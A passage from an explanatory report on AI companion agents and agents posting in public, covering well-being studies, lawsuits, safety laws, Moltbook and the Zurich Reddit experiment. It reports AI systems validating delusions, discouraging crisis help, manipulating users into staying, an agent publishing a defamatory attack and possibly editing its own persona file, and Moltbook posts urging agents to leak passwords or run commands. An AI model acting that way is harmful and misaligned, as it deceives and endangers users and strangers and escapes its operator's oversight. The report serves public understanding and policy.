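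A few people can also be strongly affected even when the average effect is small. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a related paper from OpenAI and MIT, found that emotional conversations were uncommon overall but concentrated among a small number of users.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games every day for 21 days, a comparison that Fang and colleagues lacked. It found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

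This is evidence against the idea that companions are addictive for everyone. But a trial of this size could easily have missed a difference smaller than roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Being assigned ten minutes a day with a chatbot is also different from seeking one out when unhappy.

People who already use AI companions may bond with a new agent quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 companion users and had 110 of them chat with a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their view of the chatbot began to resemble their view of their own companion. The study included no non-users, so it can't show whether they would respond the same way. But it suggests that users can become attached to a chatbot even if the company doesn't market it as a companion.

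### Evidence that companions help

The best evidence that companion agents help is for short-term loneliness. In earlier experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard explained much of the effect. In one study, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week and were less lonely after the sessions.

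Some users report much larger benefits. In a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 90% were lonely, and 3% said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students had chosen to use Replika and the survey had no comparison group, so nobody knows how they would have fared without it. Even so, a companion is available at any hour, costs little, and may be easier to talk to than someone whose judgment the user fears.

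Chatbots can also encourage users to connect with other people. In Fang and colleagues' trial, an automated classifier found that 23% of ChatGPT's text messages reminded users of the value of human connection, and about 15% suggested social activities. Such advice can still hurt, as it did for one woman in Nguyen and colleagues' data, who became more distressed when her companion encouraged her to see a therapist because she could not afford one.

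A companion could relieve loneliness at first and still lead to dependence later, so the short experiments don't contradict the concerns about heavy use. To find out whether the relief lasts, researchers would need to follow lonely people for many months in trials that compare a companion with other kinds of help.

### Delusions and despair in long conversations

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has already treated a strange idea as plausible ten times, its next reply is based partly on those ten. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer.

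Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Canada, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over three weeks in May 2025, according to The New York Times. He came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the internet's security. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He stopped believing this after he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which had not been involved in the earlier conversations and told him the discovery was very unlikely to be real.

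Despair can grow in a similar way if a chatbot keeps reflecting a user's hopelessness back to them. The harm can also reach other people. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had reportedly affirmed his false belief that she was spying on him.

Such cases make it plausible that chatbots contribute to delusions, but can't establish how much. People who are becoming delusional may talk to a chatbot more because they are ill, and some would have become just as ill without one. Researchers can't ethically measure the effect by having a chatbot encourage delusions in some people and challenge them in others.

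### When the companion changes or closes

A user can also suffer when a seemingly good relationship with an agent ends. In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, removed the app's erotic role-play. Many users said their companion had become cold or turned into someone else, and some reported reactions that De Freitas and colleagues compare to grief. Luka restored the feature the following month for people who had joined before the change.

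Shutting down a companion app can have the same effect. When Soulmate closed later in 2023, some users told the researcher Jaime Banks that they felt they had lost a relationship, and reported anxiety and trouble sleeping.

OpenAI faced a similar reaction over GPT-4o, which it had never sold as a companion. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users complained that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying users. In January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

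Nobody knows how common lasting grief is, because most of the evidence comes from interviews and online forums, where the most upset users are likely to be overrepresented. But users' distress still creates a dilemma for developers. Several lawsuits over users' deaths centred on GPT-4o, so withdrawing it may have protected some people while distressing others who depended on it.

### Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

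Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. She alleged in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that her son had become deeply attached to one of the app's characters, come to see it as a romantic partner and withdrawn from his life offline.

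In May 2025, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed, dismissing only the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped represent Garcia, the founders had to remain in the case because they were personally involved in the product. Google disagreed with the ruling and said it had not created or managed the app.

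The judge assumed Garcia's allegations were true, as judges do at this stage, and ruled only that she had a case to argue. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. No court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

The second case is still open. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they alleged ChatGPT had become their son's "suicide coach" and had systematically isolated him from the people he loved. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If that is right, many messages in this case were alarming on their own, and the failure was that nobody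 acted on them.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown significant risk factors for several years before using it. Both sides could be partly right, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still say harmful things in between. The court will therefore need to consider the whole chat history. OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal, and said in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only selected parts sealed.

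On 3 February 2026, a California Superior Court judge joined *Raine v. OpenAI* with 11 similar cases over the objections of Adam Raine's family (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The order paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to the joint proceeding. The lawyers who asked for the cases to be joined blame much of the harm on ChatGPT's design, including its memory for intimate details, human-like manner and sycophancy.

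Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 more complaints filed over two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety and of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent. No court has yet ruled on whether ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death.

### How many people are at risk

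Lawsuits show how serious the harm might be, but not how common it is. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same percentage for users who showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

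These numbers don't show that ChatGPT made 1.2 million people suicidal, because any product with this many users will reach many people in crisis. In a US government survey for 2023, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. The estimates are also uncertain because the conversations are rare. If only 0.05% of users had really shown signs of suicidal planning, and OpenAI's software had wrongly flagged another 0.1%, the estimate would still have been 0.15%.

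Even so, small changes in a chatbot's behaviour matter when so many people are in crisis. A change to the model that helped or harmed just one in a thousand of those 1.2 million people would affect 1,200 of them in a single week, and OpenAI would be unlikely to notice it in its users' ratings.

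## Which safeguards for companion agents exist, and do they work?

Safeguards exist for most known harms of companion agents, but for few of them is there good evidence that they work. In tests published in October 2026, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play with teenagers, but often failed to offer crisis help, alert parents or recognise a child who had registered as an adult. Detecting users at risk is difficult because they are so rare that most alarms are false. California and New York have passed stricter laws, but these mainly protect children, and most of their rules take effect in 2027.

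### Reminders that the user is talking to a machine

The simplest safeguard is a notice that the agent is not a person. New York's law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), requires one when a conversation begins and another at least every three hours, but does not require more than one opening notice a day. California's first companion law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires a notice if the agent could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also repeat the reminder every three hours and suggest a break.

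Many attached users already know they are talking to a machine. The New York Times reported that Sewell Setzer knew his companion wasn't a real person, and that a message above every chat said the characters' words were made up. The three-hour interval also means only heavy users see the repeated reminders. The reminder may simply be painful for a user who has nobody else to talk to.

### Crisis referral

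Since November 2025, New York has required companies that provide companion agents to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). California's SB 243 has a similar rule.

OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles distress in autumn 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company began sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said follow safety guidelines more consistently. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company also retrained GPT-5, expanded access to hotlines and added reminders to take breaks in long sessions. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's answers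 met OpenAI's standard, up from 77%. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o.

The 9% failure rate comes from cases OpenAI chose because they were hard, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. But OpenAI also wrote the standard and ran the automatic grading. The clinicians agreed on which answers were acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so a high score partly reflects whose judgment OpenAI adopted.

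*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, an outside test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute thought necessary after OpenAI launched a teen version in August 2026. The institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. It used its own standard and a different set of conversations, so the result doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's 91%. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, and gets some of its money from AI companies.

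A companion's persona can also undermine a referral to a crisis line. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls a test in which a reporter told a Character.AI character that they wanted human help. The character acted offended and discouraged them from contacting a suicide hotline. Software outside the model could show the hotline number whatever the character said, but it would still have to detect the crisis.

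From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how many referrals they made each year. These counts won't include people who needed a referral and didn't get one.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a companion agent has a million users, and 0.15% of them are at risk of suicide in a given week, in line with OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

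| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags are correct, or about one in eight, even though the detector classifies about 99% of users correctly. To make half the flags correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.14%.

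A second check makes the flags more accurate but misses more people at risk. If it confirms 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, 1,283 true flags and about 999 false ones remain, so 56% are correct. The two checks together miss 217 people at risk, compared with 75 for the first check alone. Real checks may do worse, because a novelist's dialogue or a quoted song lyric could fool both.

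People could do the second check, but reviewing 11,410 flags at five minutes each would take about 950 hours, a week's work for 24 full-time reviewers. A service with a billion weekly users would need about 24,000 reviewers.

### Responding to a doubtful flag

The response should depend on how much harm it would do if the flag were wrong. Showing a helpline number to 9,985 people who don't need it does little harm, but sending police to their homes would do a lot. The companion can also ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts, as clinicians do, and the answer gives the detector better evidence.

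Alerting a parent can save a child's life, but a false alarm may expose something private, and some parents are the cause of the distress. California's second companion law, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, tries to allow for this. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. When a company concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. The company may notify the parent only if that doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child.

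OpenAI has offered parental alerts since September 2025, and said then that trained staff would review a flag before the company contacted a parent. When the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Waiting for a pattern is a poor rule for explicit statements about suicide, because a single statement may be the only warning. Waiting does reduce false alarms, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend it for emotional overreliance.

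### The privacy cost of monitoring

A company can't detect a crisis without analysing private conversations, and people who know that staff may read their messages may stop confiding in the agent. The records can also pass to another company. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes a sale contract that transfers users' chats to the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, without asking users for consent again. Character.AI's privacy promises lapse when the sale closes, and the contract does not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules afterwards.

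Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for the sale of Character.ai, and that an earlier template for the contract included none of them. The company replies in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will keep the platform running, is committed to high privacy standards, and will not receive accounts or data of users under 18. The winning bid was over $32 million, and the court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December.

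Deleting old chats would limit this risk, but investigators may need them after a death. Adam's Law therefore requires companies to keep certain records of children's crises for at least three years.

### Age checks

Most of the new rules apply only to children, so they depend on the company knowing which users are children. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), in California the phone's operating system will ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, then send apps a signal that gives one of four age brackets. Without that signal, as in a web browser, draft regulations would let companies estimate age from a face, inspect an identity document, or use a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether the user is a minor. Asking users to state their age would not be enough. A company can avoid checking ages by giving every user the protections for children.

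OpenAI also estimates age from behaviour, using signals such as when someone is active and what they discuss. In many days of testing by the Youth AI Safety Institute, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

Each method of checking age has a weakness. A child can use a parent's phone, and software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old's face from an 18-year-old's. Checking an identity document is more accurate, but the user has to trust the company with it. New York's new law addresses part of this problem. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification and delete the age data after the check.

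### Time limits, parental controls and bans for minors

Character.AI adopted the strictest limit for minors. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November, and it capped their chats at two hours a day until then. They could still use other features, such as making stories. Removing open-ended chat prevents more harm than a reminder does, but only for teenagers the company identifies as minors, and those teenagers can move to another app.

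Adam's Law instead allows children to use companions with restrictions. By default, a child can chat for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Notifications are off, and the agent remembers nothing from earlier conversations except some settings and information needed for safety. Only a parent can change these defaults, so they still protect children whose parents never open the settings. The daily limit applies to each company's companions combined, so a teenager using apps from three companies could chat for six hours a day.

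The evidence for a two-hour limit is indirect. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who chatted longer ended up lonelier, but loneliness may have led them to chat longer. Turning off memory has a clearer rationale, because an agent that forgets a strange belief or a romance after each conversation can't build on it for months. But turning off memory would also make the agent less useful to a child who wants help with a continuing problem.

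Parental controls help only families that use them. A parent who links their ChatGPT account with a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable to the teenager and manage some settings. These controls apply to the teenager's linked account, so they would not cover a second account.

### Rules against pressure to stay

Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a companion agent from discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest in a child, flattering the child excessively, or asking for purchases to maintain the relationship. New York's new law bans 12 "unsafe" features for children. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), these include flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the agent has emotions or a real relationship with the child.

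Some of these rules are easy to test. An inspector could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit by posing as a child, saying goodbye hundreds of times and counting the manipulative replies. Flourish, the app that gave none in their audit, shows that a company can comply. Ordinary warmth is harder to regulate. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

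A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will follow it. OpenAI's guidelines say that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in teenagers or suggest that it has feelings for them. The institute found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend when testers treated it like a person.

The EU's AI Act, which also protects adults, has since February 2025 banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that distort someone's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A companion that pleads with a user not to leave, and gets a few extra messages as a result, probably doesn't cause enough harm to be banned. Months of pressure on an isolated user might, but a regulator would have to link the harm to the technique.

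### Warning before a companion changes

Users can prepare for the loss of a companion if they know it is coming. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared, and pointed them to support resources and a way to export their data. That was better than Replika's abrupt change in 2023. But an export doesn't include the model, so users can reread their chats but can't continue them.

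Neither SB 243 nor Adam's Law requires companies to give notice before withdrawing a companion agent's features. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 called for such notice from companies that offer human-like services. Giving notice has little downside, except when a feature is dangerous enough to remove at once.

### The law in December 2026

The table lists the main US laws on companion agents. Mitrani gives the penalties for New York's first law in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, and LaCasse gives those for the state's second.

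| Law | Starts | Main duties | Penalties or damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | 5 November 2025 | Reminders and crisis referral | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Disclosure and crisis referral | At least $1,000 per violation to an injured person who sues |
| New York, 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Age checks and 12 banned features for minors | Up to $25,000 per violation |
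| California, Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, mostly from 1 July | Age checks, limits for minors, risk assessments and audits | Up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional |

Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors. As the two laws are worded, the repeal takes effect in January 2027 and the replacement six months later, which appears to leave a gap.

Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. This will probably exclude most dedicated companion apps, including Character.AI, which attracted a bid of little more than $32 million for its whole platform. Larger companies have until 2029 to complete their first audit.

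The US Federal Trade Commission has so far set no rules for companions, but it has begun studying them. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test companions for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which does not let it penalize companies for what it finds, though the answers could lead to enforcement later.

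Italy acted earlier under data protection law. In February 2023, its privacy regulator ordered Replika to stop using Italians' data, and in 2025 it fined the app's maker, Luka, €5 million. The regulator found that Luka had no proper legal basis for using the data and no working age check. Data protection law is easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation because the regulator does not have to prove that an app made anyone lonely or dependent.

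China's draft rules required more in a crisis than any of the American laws. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a person had to take over the conversation and the company had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The rules also required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a child could use a companion for emotional support. A human takeover would avoid many of the model's mistakes, but it might need as many staff as calculated above if software flags more than explicit statements.

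### Objections and replies

Critics say that some of these rules violate free speech. The trade group NetChoice makes this argument about social media laws, and *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes its challenge to one that makes websites display warnings written by the state. Courts have disagreed about age checks. *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that a judge blocked Nebraska's age checks for social media but let the state require a dashboard for parents. The same month, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over a similar law. Masnick and Gellis criticise that ruling in *netchoice* as a product of moral panic.

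These rulings don't settle the question for companions. US courts usually allow the government to require short factual statements about a product, so a required "this is an AI" notice should be easier to defend than a disputed health warning. Bans on flattery or simulated emotion are harder to defend because they regulate what the agent says. Supporters can reply that the rules govern the design of a product for children. They can also point to the Setzer case, in which the judge declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

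Another objection is that restrictions take support away from lonely people. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by the think tank ITIF, warns against cutting children off from useful tools and favors parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. This concern is most serious for a teenager who can't safely talk to anyone at home. Adam's Law partly addresses it by allowing limited use and protecting information about abuse and neglect. But the law also gives companies a reason to ban minors, because those that do avoid nearly all of its other duties.

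Ambrose also considers age verification ineffective. The institute's tests support her doubts about estimating age from behaviour, and a determined teenager will get past most checks. A check can still protect children who don't try to evade it. Protecting every user would make age checks unnecessary, but few companies are likely to limit paying adults to two hours a day.

Companies disagree about the cost. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported Adam's Law. The California State Assembly's *AB 2023*, an analysis of a related bill, records an objection that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The audit exemption answers much of that objection, but it gives children who use small companion apps less protection.

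## What goes wrong when agents take part in public conversation?

Agents that post in public can defame, deceive or overwhelm people who never agreed to deal with them. The best-documented cases are an agent's attack on a volunteer programmer, a social network built for agents, and a secret persuasion experiment on Reddit. In each case, outsiders struggled to find out who was behind an account and how much of its behavior that person had decided.

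When an agent targets someone in a public post, other people and agents will read the post even if that person ignores it, whereas someone who dislikes a companion agent can stop talking to it.

### An attack over a rejected contribution

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, one of its volunteer maintainers, Scott Shambaugh, turned down a code change from an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work unattended on its owner's computer.

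The project accepts new code only if a person who understands it takes part. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners. In his series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that he spent longer describing the task than he would have spent doing it, because the point was to teach someone.

Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, recounts that the agent replied in the project's public discussion with a link to its own blog. It had published some 1,100 words there accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. In his first account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes how the agent combed through his past contributions, looked up personal information and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed "Research is weaponizable"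 among the lessons it had learned. It later apologised but left the attack online.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story and quoted Shambaugh as saying things that an AI tool had made up. The maintainers decided that the proposed speed-up was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted it from a person either.

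### What the operator had set up

The agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days and called the project a social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had also told it to blog often, which saved them reading its messages. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, though the statement includes "I did tell it what to say", apparently a slip for "did not". After the complaints began, the operator told the agent to act more professionally.

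OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. Nothing in the file mentioned attacking anyone. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have written it.

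Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person wrote it while posing as an agent at 5%. These are his own estimates, and he was the target of the attack. His best evidence is the account's activity log, which shows that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This makes it unlikely that a person was typing, but the operator could have sent an instruction at any point.

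On either of the first two versions, the operator bears much of the responsibility, because they gave the agent a combative persona and a public blog with no reviewer. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so none of those companies could see everything the agent did.

Fixing bugs in a volunteer project involves asking strangers for their time, and they sometimes say no. Testing the agent's code would not have shown how it would respond to a refusal. The operator also could not assume that a model's safety training for chat would cover this, as Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude showed.

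### How much of Moltbook was the agents' own doing?

MJ Rathbun had spent time on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. People could watch but were not supposed to post. Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness, announcing a lobster-themed religion and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called this the very early stages of the singularity, the point when AI progress is beyond human control.

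*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so one left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give about 1.3, which suggests that somebody was prompting the agent by hand.

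Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he treats as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. He also looked for the first appearance of six themes that had made headlines, and none came from a clearly autonomous account. The founding post of the lobster religion said that 63 "Prophet seats" remained. The phrase "my human", which many readers found touching, was in the instructions Moltbook gave every agent.

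The percentages are less reliable than they look, because an agent that wakes every four hours but posts only when it finds something to answer will also leave uneven gaps. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, which he attributes to regular agents having to wait for their owners to notice. But he also reports an unusually high share of regular accounts over the first few days and says this was because they needed no manual help, which contradicts his first explanation. The finding that people started the most famous posts also rests partly on this method, although other investigators traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or found that the posts shown had never existed.

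The agents rarely engaged with one another in their conversations. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days. More than 91% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started, and about 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human networks.

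Some of the posts were dangerous to other agents and their owners. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classified 18.3% of 228,684 posts as harmful, but most of these were in a "manipulative" category that 10a Labs concedes may be too broad. A firmer figure is the 1.5% of all posts that its classifier labelled malicious, such as those urging agents to hand over passwords, install untrusted add-ons or run commands on their owners' computers. If malicious posts were spread randomly, an agent that read 100 posts would have a 78% chance of seeing at least one.

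Agents also gave away secrets. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports finding passwords and crypto wallet recovery phrases in public posts. When the researchers fine-tuned a language model on Moltbook text, its truthfulness score fell from 0.366 to 0.187. Fine-tuning can damage a model even when the data are harmless, so the fall alone doesn't show that Moltbook text is especially harmful. Overall, Brach and colleagues judged the site to be more of a "harmless slopocalypse".

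### An experiment on people who had not agreed to it

The agents on Moltbook mostly talked to each other, whereas researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-written comments to argue with people who thought the commenters were human. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted the comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who reconsiders awards the commenter a "delta".

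The researchers' abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes their method. Software assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. Language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

| Condition | What the model used | Comments earning a delta (95% interval) |
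|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 17% (12–23%) |
| Personalised | The post, plus the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics as guessed from their history | 18% (13–25%) |
| Community style | Fine-tuning on comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5–14%) |
| Human commenters | | 3% (2–3%) |

The researchers probably overstated their findings when they concluded that AI could be three to six times as persuasive as people. They commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they left out posts that were later deleted. People who deleted their posts may have differed from those who did not. The Decoder reports totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of under 8%, though the comment count probably includes follow-up replies. People in a community devoted to changing minds also award deltas out of courtesy, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted.

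Profiling the authors seems to have added little, since the generic replies did almost as well. This fits the larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), which tested 19 models on 76,977 participants and found that persuasiveness depended mainly on how developers trained and prompted a model.

The accounts also used false identities, which according to the community's moderators included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Besides deceiving people, this weakens the experiment, because an author may have been persuaded by a claimed experience rather than by the argument. Human readers weighing that experience had no way of knowing it was invented.

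The researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the community's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. The moderators pointed out that they had helped more than a dozen research teams and that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum. A copy can't show whether a real poster would change their mind, but the researchers could have asked the moderators first.

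The abstract says that the university's ethics committee approved the study. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and that its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, but judged the risks minimal and said it could not block publication. In judging the risks, the university considered the comments' content but not the deception itself. The researchers later chose not to publish, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the faculty's ethics committee planned stricter reviews.

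### Reputation, volume and coordinated accounts

People who lie in public risk their reputations. When Ars Technica printed the false quotations, its reporter apologised under his own name, and readers knew whom to blame. The agent MJ Rathbun had no career or friendships to lose, and its operator was anonymous. Other agents don't provide this social pressure either. On Moltbook, only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's behaviour there depends mostly on its SOUL.md file and hardly at all on how others react.

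Agents can also write faster than people can reply. Shambaugh spent hours on his first reply to one post. If one operator ran 100 agents and each published one attack an hour for 59 hours, they would produce 5,900 posts. At five minutes each, the target would need about 490 hours, or 12 working weeks, to read them all, not counting time spent replying.

Floods on this scale have already happened. Li found that four Moltbook accounts wrote 32% of all comments in his initial data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that a single script ran the accounts. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns, one of which peaked at about 5,000 posts in a minute.

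A filter that looks for repeated text might have missed Li's four accounts, since their comments were more varied than other users'. Their timing exposed them, but an operator can disguise timing with random delays, as the Zurich team did. Even so, Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit's spam filters had hidden 21 of the team's 34 accounts, although the researchers said no user had voiced suspicion. Studies like these can count only the accounts that somebody caught, so they don't show how many careful networks operate on ordinary social media. Operators who reward agents for attention could increase disinformation, since one of El and Zou's models spread more of it after training on an audience's approval.

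### What the rules could require

The most obvious rule is that an agent must disclose that it is an agent. MJ Rathbun did, and this helped Shambaugh, who knew at once that he was not dealing with an obsessive stranger who might hurt him. But the disclosure also got the contribution rejected, which gives other operators a reason not to disclose. The New York and California laws on companions require notices only to a product's own users, so they don't protect a stranger who encounters an agent on a forum.

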